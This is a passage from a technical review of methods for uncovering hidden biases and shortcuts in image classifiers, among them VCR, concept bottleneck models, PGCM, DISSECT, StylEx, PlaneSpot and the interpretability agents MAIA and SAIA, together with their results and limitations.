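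Janizek and colleagues came closer to discovering an unsuspected bias with another version of the model. The words "collar", "neck", "teeth" and "hair" lowered its "malignant" score, and the best-matching images showed faces, necks and scalps. When they generated images of skin on a face or scalp, the score was lower than for plain skin. They warn that such a model could miss cancers in these places. The concern is reasonable, but the generated images contained no lesions, so the experiment doesn't measure how often this would happen.

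They also tested about 10,000 words on 400 chest X-rays. One of the top words for "abnormal" was "wiring", and the matching X-rays showed pacemaker wires and the leads of heart monitors. The wires are a plausible shortcut for the classifier, because doctors attach such devices to patients they already believe to be ill. The team did not add or remove wires to confirm that the classifier relies on them.

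VCR needs the model's gradients, so an outsider cannot run it on a commercial model that only returns answers.

### Ten thousand tests at once

A test at the 5% level wrongly gives a significant result for an irrelevant concept 5% of the time, so testing 10,000 irrelevant concepts produces about 500 false findings. If the list also contained 100 concepts that do matter, and the test found them all, about five out of six findings would still be false.

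To guard against this, VCR repeats the procedure on resampled versions of the image collection, uses a t-test to check whether each word's average importance differs from zero, and applies a Bonferroni correction. With 10,000 words, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 10,000 = 0.000005, which reduces the expected number of false findings from 500 to 0.05. The stricter threshold also makes weak but real effects harder to detect.

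The correction works only if irrelevant words have an average importance of zero, which is doubtful. Almost any direction in the activation space will raise or lower the score slightly, and the resampled collections all draw on the same images. As with TCAV, more runs can therefore make a tiny effect statistically significant. A word's average importance must be about 1.2 standard deviations from zero to pass with 25 runs, as in the X-ray experiment, but only about 0.2 with 500 runs.

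A better baseline would be the importance scores of meaningless letter strings put through the same steps. Nicolson and colleagues do something similar for TCAV, comparing a concept's scores with those of random CAVs. If "tattoo" scores far higher than any of 10,000 random strings, the finding is much more reliable.

A word can also pass a strict test because it is correlated with the feature that matters. When Janizek and colleagues had a model distinguish fish from golf balls, the top words for fish included "carp" and "freshwater", but also "Suriname", "Nunavut" and "syndicate". The last three are easy to dismiss, but a misleading word might be harder to spot in a medical audit.

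VCR cannot easily separate correlated words. It calculates each word's direction from that word's similarities to the images, so two words with nearly the same similarities get nearly the same direction. Every direction is also a combination of the rows of $A$, so with 328 images, a list of 20,000 words gives at most 328 independent directions, and adding more words cannot raise that limit.

Other work with CLIP-like models has produced similar results. In *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts* (2026), the top phrases for the class "caterpillar" include "a lettuce". *Sparse CLIP* (2026) names features from a list of 98,619 words. One feature responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but its top words are mostly names of cities. It is therefore safer to use a top word to find a group of images, and to look at those images before drawing a conclusion.

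### Fixing the words before finding the directions

VCR fits each word separately, so its ranking doesn't show whether the top words together account for a prediction. Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, address this with language-anchored decomposition (LAD). ICE and CRAFT split the activations into amounts and directions, $A \approx UW$, and learn both. LAD takes the amounts from CLIP and learns only the directions:

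$$A \approx SW$$

For each class, a language model suggests 25 short phrases, such as "pointy ears" for a cat. LAD then draws a small red circle at each position of a grid in turn and measures how well each marked image matches each phrase. These similarities fill the table $S$. The rows of $W$ are the non-negative directions that best rebuild the classifier's activations from $S$. For a new image, LAD keeps $W$ fixed and estimates the amounts in $S$ from the activations, without using CLIP.

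Akash and colleagues measured faithfulness with two tests. Insertion adds the most important concepts first and measures how much of the classifier's performance returns. Deletion removes these concepts and measures how much performance is lost. Higher scores are better on both. FACE, one of the methods they compared with LAD, also learns unnamed concepts but trains them to preserve the classifier's output.

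| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Deletion, retinas | Deletion, skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.954 | 0.418 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.863 | 0.254 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.850 | 0.366 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.455 | – |

The ImageNet results cover 500 classes and a ResNet-34. Learning the amounts instead of taking them from CLIP lowered the deletion score on ImageNet from 0.902 to 0.507, so the phrases seem to help LAD find directions that matter to the classifier.

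Neither measure tests whether the names are right. A direction called "pointy ears" could be essential to the prediction but represent fur. A useful control would be to explain images of cats with the phrases for electric guitars. If the deletion score remained high, it would be weak evidence that the names are right.

Some of the team's own pictures give reason for caution. On skin lesions, the named concepts mostly marked the border and surrounding skin instead of the interior, which dermatologists consider more important. On a vision transformer, the phrase "cold blooded" for a crocodile highlighted rocks and water. The deletion score on that network was only 0.02, but it isn't comparable with the others because the transformer classifies from a separate vector that the deletion leaves intact.

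LAD's list contains thousands of phrases in total but only 25 for each class, which a language model generates from the class name. These phrases can include some context, such as "paramedics nearby" for ambulances, but the model would be much less likely to suggest a hospital tag for pneumonia. LAD also favors phrases that match the average image of the class, so it is less likely to include a phrase for a shortcut that appears in only a few images.

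### Predicting the names first

Concept bottleneck models build named concepts into the classifier. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) write such a model as $f(g(x))$, where $g$ predicts the concepts from the image $x$ and $f$ predicts the class from the concepts. They used 10 clinical signs to grade arthritis in knee X-rays and 112 attributes, such as wing colour, to identify 200 bird species.

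The two parts can learn one after the other or together. Joint training minimises

$$L_Y\big(f(g(x)),\,y\big) + \lambda\sum_j L_j\big(g_j(x),\,c_j\big)$$

The first term penalises errors in the class $y$ and the second penalises errors in the concepts $c_j$. The jointly trained model misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 24.3% when $g$ was trained first and 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee X-rays, the bottleneck models were slightly more accurate than the ordinary network.

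A user can also correct the concept values. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact can change that value and get a new grade. In principle, the design keeps out unexpected biases, since a hospital tag can affect the grade only by changing one of the 10 named signs.

Labelling thousands of images with every concept is expensive, so several recent designs ask a language model for concepts that suit each class name and use a vision-language model in place of human labels. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes these designs and reports a serious flaw in many of them. If the step from image features to concepts and the step from concepts to classes are both linear, they combine into a single linear step, and the concept names make no difference.

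Suppose an image has two activations, $z_1$ and $z_2$, and the model calculates "wing" as $z_1 + z_2$ and "beak" as $z_1 - z_2$. A class score of $3z_1 + z_2$ is then 2 × wing + 1 × beak. The score would be the same if the two concepts had any other names, even though this explanation sounds reasonable. Tapli and colleagues reached more than 85% accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes using random strings of letters as concepts, and again using terms from Roman law.

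The proposed remedy is to make $g$ non-linear. Accuracy with random strings as concept names then fell by about 25 points to roughly 60%, while relevant concepts still gave about 85%. Guessing would give 1%. The names matter more after this change, but high accuracy still doesn't show that they are correct.

Tapli and colleagues also propose checking a list before training by measuring how evenly an image's similarities are spread over its 100 best-matching concepts. Lower values are better, and a completely even spread gives 4.61. On ImageNet, relevant concepts scored 3.66 and Roman law 4.50. On the birds, the human-chosen attributes scored 4.31 and Roman law 4.49, a much smaller gap.

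### What concept scores carry besides their names

The random strings are an extreme case of leakage, in which concept scores contain information that their names do not express. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as

$$I(\hat{C}_i;\,Y) > I(C_i;\,Y)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another, $\hat{C}_i$ is the predicted concept, $C_i$ the true one and $Y$ the class. Suppose that two species both have curved beaks, but the model usually gives "curved beak" a score of 0.81 for one and 0.93 for the other. The second part of the model can use this difference to tell them apart, although both scores simply mean "yes" to the user.

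A simpler measure, in *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), is how much more accurate a model is than the best possible predictor that uses the true concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) estimated this for the bird photographs. The best classifier given the attributes a person had marked in each photograph identified the species in 37.5% of cases, while a standard concept bottleneck model reached 72.6%. The gap is large, although 37.5% is not a strict limit because the labels contain mistakes and cannot express shades of difference.

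The training labels cause part of the problem. Koh and colleagues used a majority vote to give all birds of a species the same attributes. These labels agree with what people marked in the individual photographs only about 82% of the time. The standard model predicts the majority-vote labels with 95% accuracy, which is possible only if it recognises the species and then predicts attributes that the photograph doesn't show.

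Saralajew and colleagues then limited each concept score to a small patch of the image and measured how well a simple classifier could identify the species from the scores:

| What each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from the concept scores |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the image (ResNet-50) | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| A patch 33 pixels wide | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| A patch 17 pixels wide | 84.0% | 32.0% |
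| A patch 9 pixels wide | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Small patches removed much of the extra information, but they didn't make the names accurate. With the 33-pixel patches, the model predicted body, wing and tail concepts mainly from the bird's head, which is a good clue to the species. The strongest patch was on or near the right part for 80% of head concepts and 18% of body concepts. Better labels, made for each photograph, helped by raising the figure for body concepts to 46%, though the figure for head concepts fell to 59%.

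The same team tested a concept embedding model, which passes several numbers per concept to the classifier instead of one score. When they blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to, the concept's score fell by an average of only 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the predicted species changed in 19.4% of cases. A user who looked only at the concept scores would hardly have noticed a change.

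Leakage can let a model use legitimate evidence that is missing from the list, but it can also let it use a shortcut. If a skin classifier has no concept for ink, the ink might raise the score for "blue-whitish veil", and the explanation would then look medically sound.

A model can also have a low leakage score because it does not use its concepts to predict the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for a design called ECBM, which predicts the class from the image instead, and 0.0523 for a standard bottleneck model.

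### Attaching pictures to the names

*Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that lets the user check what a concept name stands for in the model. The prototype-grounded concept model (PGCM) cuts an image into parts, such as the hair, lips, nose and skin of a face. It compares each part with a set of prototypes, which are parts of training images, and assigns that part the concepts of the prototypes it most resembles. It then predicts the class from these concepts alone, each of which is either present or absent.

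The user can inspect a table that lists every prototype with its picture and its concepts. If only two prototypes carry the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like the first picture or the second". The model recalculates each prototype's vector from its picture, so the vector cannot contain anything that is absent from the pixels. (A person may still overlook something in those pixels, such as faint traces of compression.)

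On photographs of faces, PGCM with 120 prototypes predicted 78.5% of the concepts and 83.0% of the final labels correctly, compared with 81.3% and 84.0% for a standard bottleneck model. The benefit was clearer when the training labels were wrong. Colamonaco and colleagues mislabelled 30% of the threes and fours in a set of handwritten digits, so some prototypes paired a picture of one digit with the label of another. Removing these prototypes raised concept accuracy from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%.

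Colamonaco and colleagues argue that yes-or-no concepts also prevent leakage, but the bird experiments suggest that this depends on the labels. When Saralajew and colleagues rounded a standard bottleneck model's scores to yes or no, the species accuracy they could recover fell only from 69.0% to 68.5%. If every species has its own fixed combination of 112 attributes, a model can use that combination as an identifier for the species.

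PGCM also covers everything outside the part it's examining, so a tag in the corner of a photograph cannot affect the concepts for a nose. This protects the model from some shortcuts, but it doesn't reveal them. Someone still has to choose the concepts beforehand, and for the faces the team chose the parts too. According to Saralajew and colleagues, PGCM treats a bird photograph as a single part, which gives no such protection against the background.

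### Features without a word

VCR found surgical ink even though its word list had no term for it, because "tattoo" was close enough and the ink was easy to see in the matching images. This won't work for every feature, since a word list is unlikely to include a property that nobody can describe. Nauta and colleagues, for example, couldn't say what some of PIP-Net's ankle prototypes had matched.

The vision-language model must also detect the feature. Like ConceptScope, VCR would miss traces of JPEG compression if CLIP did not detect them, because no word's similarity scores would vary with them. A similar weakness might explain why VCR failed on left and right, though Janizek and colleagues did not test this.

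A medical version of CLIP, such as the one Akash and colleagues used for retinas and skin lesions, may detect more of what matters to doctors, but it won't necessarily detect differences between scanners or file formats. A developer could test whether it detects a particular difference by comparing its vectors for images with and without that difference, but she would have to think of the difference first.

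## What can searches without patches or a concept list find?

A developer can use an image generator to alter a photograph until the classifier's prediction changes, then compare the two versions. The altered photograph is a counterfactual explanation because it shows how the original would have had to differ to get another prediction. The alteration can affect a small detail or the entire image, so the developer doesn't have to choose a patch size or list concepts first.

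### Two routes to a smile

A classifier can have several reasons for the same prediction, but most earlier generators of this kind found only one. Ghandeharioun, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DISSECT*, train a generator to find several. The user sets the number of routes, $K$. Given a photograph, a route number $k$ and a target probability $\alpha$, the generator produces an altered photograph $\bar{x}$, to which the classifier $f$ should give the probability $\alpha$. Training minimises

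$$-\big[\alpha \log f(\bar{x}) + (1-\alpha)\log(1-f(\bar{x}))\big]$$

together with several other losses. With a target of 0.9, this expression is 0.33 if the classifier's output is 0.9 and 0.69 if the output is 0.5.

A second network, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish altered photographs from real ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic images. Two further losses limit the alteration. One trains the generator to return the original photograph when the target equals the classifier's original output, and the other trains it to undo its own changes. A third network compares the original with the altered version and predicts which route the generator took. If routes 1 and 2 both turned hair blond, this network could not distinguish them, and the generator would be penalized.

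To test DISSECT, the team trained a classifier to recognise smiles. In its training photographs, everyone who smiled had blond hair or bangs, and everyone else had dark hair and no bangs. With two routes, DISSECT found both biases. As the target probability rose, one route mainly turned the hair blond, while the other added bangs without changing the colour. When the team added a second route to an earlier method, EPE, both routes made the same change. A separate network identified which route was used in 96.1% of cases for DISSECT and 15.2% for the modified EPE.

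In another experiment, the team drew more than 2,600 artificial skin lesions and added surgical markings to melanomas more often than to benign lesions. Some of DISSECT's routes made the lesion asymmetrical, jagged or unevenly coloured, which are real signs of melanoma. Another added surgical markings, even though the team had not given the method example pictures of markings or a word for them.

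These are good results for planted biases, but the face experiment was convenient because the number of routes matched the number of biases, with two of each. An auditor would have to guess how many routes to use. The experiments also included no test with users, so the researchers interpreted the changes themselves. Ghandeharioun and colleagues warn that DISSECT is not guaranteed to find every bias and that some routes may not make sense to people.

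### What a generator leaves out

A generator can reveal a bias only if it can draw the feature involved. *Explaining in Style* (2021), by a team at Google, tests how much this matters. Its system, StylEx, uses StyleGAN2, a generator with many internal settings that each tend to control one visible property. During training, the generator rebuilds photographs, and a loss penalises any difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and the rebuilt version. The generator therefore has to preserve whatever the classifier uses, even a tiny detail.

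StylEx then searches the settings. For example, to explain "sick leaf", it takes photographs that the classifier labels healthy, turns each setting up and down, and records how the "sick" score changes. It keeps the setting with the largest average effect, removes the photographs for which that setting made a large difference, and repeats the search on the rest.

The team measured how many of 1,000 photographs changed class when StylEx adjusted at most ten settings. They compared this with a generator that had learned to draw the same kind of image without any information from the classifier:

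| Classifier | Generator trained without the classifier | Generator trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats and dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Wild cats | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy and sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Healthy and diseased retinas | 0.0% | 100% |

The classifier's information made almost no difference for faces, but without it the generator produced only healthy retinas. A developer who used the generator without that information to audit the retina classifier would have found nothing, whatever the classifier relied on.

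People could also recognise the changes. In a test on faces, leaves, cats and dogs, participants saw two examples of each change and then identified it in a new animation 92% to 98% of the time. When other participants described the most important change for the age classifier, all used the word "glasses". The test did not include retinas, where laypeople would have had more trouble. *Explaining in Style* reports that the changes to retinas match published signs of the disease well, but eye doctors did not interpret them. Gradual changes may help experts, as Ghandeharioun and colleagues cite a study in which pathologists worked faster with a tool that let them increase a concept step by step than with examples alone.

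Both DISSECT and StylEx can in principle change the blur or brightness of a whole photograph, since neither ties a change to a region, but neither team planted a bias of this kind. Training with the classifier is also risky, because it rewards any change that moves the classifier's output, including one too faint for a person to notice. The generator could visibly add bangs to a face while an invisible trace, like the faint noise that misled ProtoPNet in Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, causes most of the change in the classifier's output. The discriminator might not prevent this, because real photographs contain such traces too.

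### Searching for an unknown bias

Training a new generator for every classifier takes effort. Li and Xu (2021), in *Discover the Unknown Biased Attribute of an Image Classifier*, use an existing generator and leave it unchanged. It turns a list of numbers $z$ into a picture, and moving $z$ in some direction changes the picture gradually, for example by making a face look older. Li and Xu search for a direction $w$ of length 1 that strongly affects the classifier. They generate $N$ pictures $G(z + \alpha_i w)$ at evenly spaced steps $\alpha_i$ and calculate the total variation

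$$TV = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N-1} |P_{i+1} - P_i|$$

where $P_i$ is the classifier's output for picture $i$. If three pictures get outputs of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, the total variation is (0.2 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.25. The search adjusts the direction to make this number as large as possible.

The easiest way to change a gender classifier's output is to change the person's gender, which would reveal nothing. Li and Xu therefore penalise directions that overlap with the direction for gender. The user can exclude known biases in the same way. When Li and Xu excluded age, glasses, pose and smiling, the search found lighting for one gender classifier and baldness or hair length for another. Some effects were small. In one example, the probability of "male" fell only from 1.00 to 0.90.

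For other classifiers, the search found the shade of a cat's fur, whether a tower was the Eiffel Tower, and the number of beds in a bedroom. A single patch would represent lighting and the number of beds badly, because lighting affects the whole image and ProtoPNet cannot count beds.

Li and Xu planted biases in classifiers for two collections of simple images and compared the direction their search found with the true one. Ignoring the sign, the average cosine similarity was 0.23 for one collection and 0.17 for the other. A random direction would do about as well, averaging about 0.26 in the 10-dimensional spaces they used. Most of the search's advantage over other methods came from avoiding the property the classifier was supposed to recognise. On faces, the search scored 0.06 and 0.17 in a 512-dimensional space, where a random direction would average about 0.04, but the reference direction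 there was an estimate.

The better evidence comes from ten people who named the changes without knowing which method had produced them. In three of the four face experiments, their most common answer was lighting, or baldness and hair length. In the fourth it was age, which the search should have excluded. Li and Xu also acknowledge that the change in lighting sometimes altered the person's beard, so a user who sees both change at once cannot tell which one affected the classifier.

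The generator's training images limit the search as well. If they contain no hospital tags, no direction will produce one. Li and Xu suggest training the generator on the same images as the classifier, or on a larger and more varied collection. Even that may not be enough, because StylEx's retina generator missed the disease although it was trained on retinal images.

### Grouping a classifier's mistakes

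Another approach is to look for blind spots, which are groups of images that share something a person can recognise and on which a classifier does much worse than on other images. This requires no generated images, only the classifier and a collection of labelled images. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, observed that researchers had put more effort into inventing methods for finding blind spots than into defining the problem or testing solutions.

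Their own method, PlaneSpot, takes all images of one class and reduces the classifier's activations for each image to two numbers, so that images with similar activations lie close together on a plane. It adds the classifier's confidence as a third number and groups nearby points. It then ranks the groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors. A group of 50 images with 20 errors would score 0.4 × 20 = 8 and rank above a group of 10 images with 8 errors, which would score 0.8 × 8 = 6.4.

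A group full of errors can still be misleading. Plumb and colleagues imagine a classifier that recognises 90% of zebras photographed with people. If a method returns only the 10% that the classifier got wrong, a user might conclude that the classifier never recognises a zebra next to a person. A random selection of mistakes would also have a high error rate, even if the images had nothing in common.

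To measure such failures, they needed classifiers with fully known blind spots. They generated pictures of simple shapes and trained networks to detect squares, but mislabeled every training picture in a chosen group, such as pictures with both a square and a circle. The networks were right about 99% of the time outside these groups and almost never inside them. They created 100 test cases with one to three blind spots each. For each case, they could calculate what share of the real blind spots a method found and what share of the groups it reported were false alarms.

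PlaneSpot was competitive with three existing methods, Spotlight, Barlow and Domino, and often did better. The methods' performance depended on the number of blind spots and the features that defined them, and the team found the same trends in experiments with real photographs. But these blind spots were unusually severe, because the networks failed on nearly every image in them. Later error-based methods improved on Domino, which was the weakest of the three methods that Choi and Lim compared with ConceptScope in 2025.

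The images in a group can share any property of the whole image, including blur or poor lighting, if the property affects the activations. The choice of activations can introduce a bias, though. PlaneSpot uses the classifier's activations, while Domino uses CLIP's and could miss a difference that CLIP's activations don't capture. With either method, a person has to look at each group and work out what its images share.

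The greater problem is that a shortcut may cause no errors in the available images. In Nauta and colleagues' skin-lesion photographs, for example, colour charts appeared only with benign lesions, so they caused PIP-Net no errors. A search for errors could not have linked any to the charts until somebody added photographs of malignant lesions with charts.

### Agents that run their own experiments

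An AI agent can create the missing photographs. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which uses GPT-4V, a language model that also processes images. MAIA writes short programs that combine tools for retrieving the real images that most strongly activate part of a network, generating new images from a description, and editing existing ones. If a network seems to respond to bow ties, for example, MAIA can replace the bow tie in a picture with a plain shirt and measure whether the activation falls. It then revises its hypothesis and tests again.

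One test of MAIA used synthetic images of four dog breeds, with each breed linked to one kind of background in the training images and a different kind in the test images. MAIA examined 50 of the most informative activation channels in a ResNet-18 and kept 22 that seemed to respond to a breed whatever the background. A new last layer that used only these channels reached 83.7% accuracy on the test images, compared with 73.1% for the original network and 70.5% for 22 random channels. This improvement is useful in practice, but MAIA had been given the task of avoiding spurious features.

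Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to look for biases in an ImageNet classifier. This is closer to a real audit, but the search found only broad kinds of failure, and they give no success rate. They recommend human supervision because MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or favoured evidence for its own hypothesis. The image tools also sometimes failed to make the requested change. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses a version of MAIA for a narrower task, labelling individual visual concepts from a sparse autoencoder.

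*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) adds a check on the agent's conclusion. Suppose the agent, SAIA, concludes that a classifier recognises teddy bears more easily in educational settings. A separate copy of the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes descriptions of teddy bears in such settings and elsewhere, and an image generator turns them into pictures. If the classifier's scores for the two sets don't differ enough, SAIA studies the exceptions and starts again. In this example, it found that pictures of a child playing with the bear scored highest. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

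The tests of SAIA used 130 artificial classifiers with 18 kinds of planted bias. Each classifier combined an object detector with a second model that checked for an attribute, such as a beach behind a bird, and lowered the score if the attribute was missing. SAIA's descriptions predicted the classifiers' behaviour better than MAIA's did. When the planted bias was strong, GPT-4 judged SAIA's description closer to the truth than a competitor's in 59% to 62% of comparisons, a modest lead given that 50% would mean no preference.

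Ten more classifiers had two planted biases each. In five of them, an image needed both attributes to get a high score, for example a bench that was wooden and on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of the five. In the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one. MAIA never found both. The harder task, where either attribute was enough, resembles the smile classifier, which accepted blond hair or bangs. SAIA probably stopped once it had one good explanation, whereas DISSECT's training penalises a second explanation that repeats the first.

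SAIA also examined two widely used models and found that CLIP recognises teachers partly by their classrooms, and that YOLOv8, an object detector, relies on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. Nobody had planted these biases or told the agent where to look. But the evidence for them comes mostly from generated pictures, and a picture of a street without a crosswalk may differ from one with a crosswalk in other ways too, such as the size of the pedestrian.

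An agent returns a sentence, so a person doesn't have to guess what a series of pictures has in common, but somebody still has to check the experiments and decide whether the classifier's reliance on that feature is harmful. When Li and colleagues tested classifiers with unusual biases, such as one that recognised aprons better on men than on women, SAIA described these biases less accurately than more familiar ones, though its descriptions improved over several rounds. Li and colleagues suspect that the language model's assumptions limited the hypotheses it considered. A newer language model would probably do better than GPT-4V or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and MAIA's results have already improved with a better image generator.

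SAIA's planted biases involved colours, materials, settings, backgrounds and people, but not blur or brightness. Once an agent had thought of blur, it could test for it quite easily by blurring real photographs and measuring the change in the score. JPEG compression would be just as easy to test, but an agent that looked only at the pictures would have little reason to suspect it.
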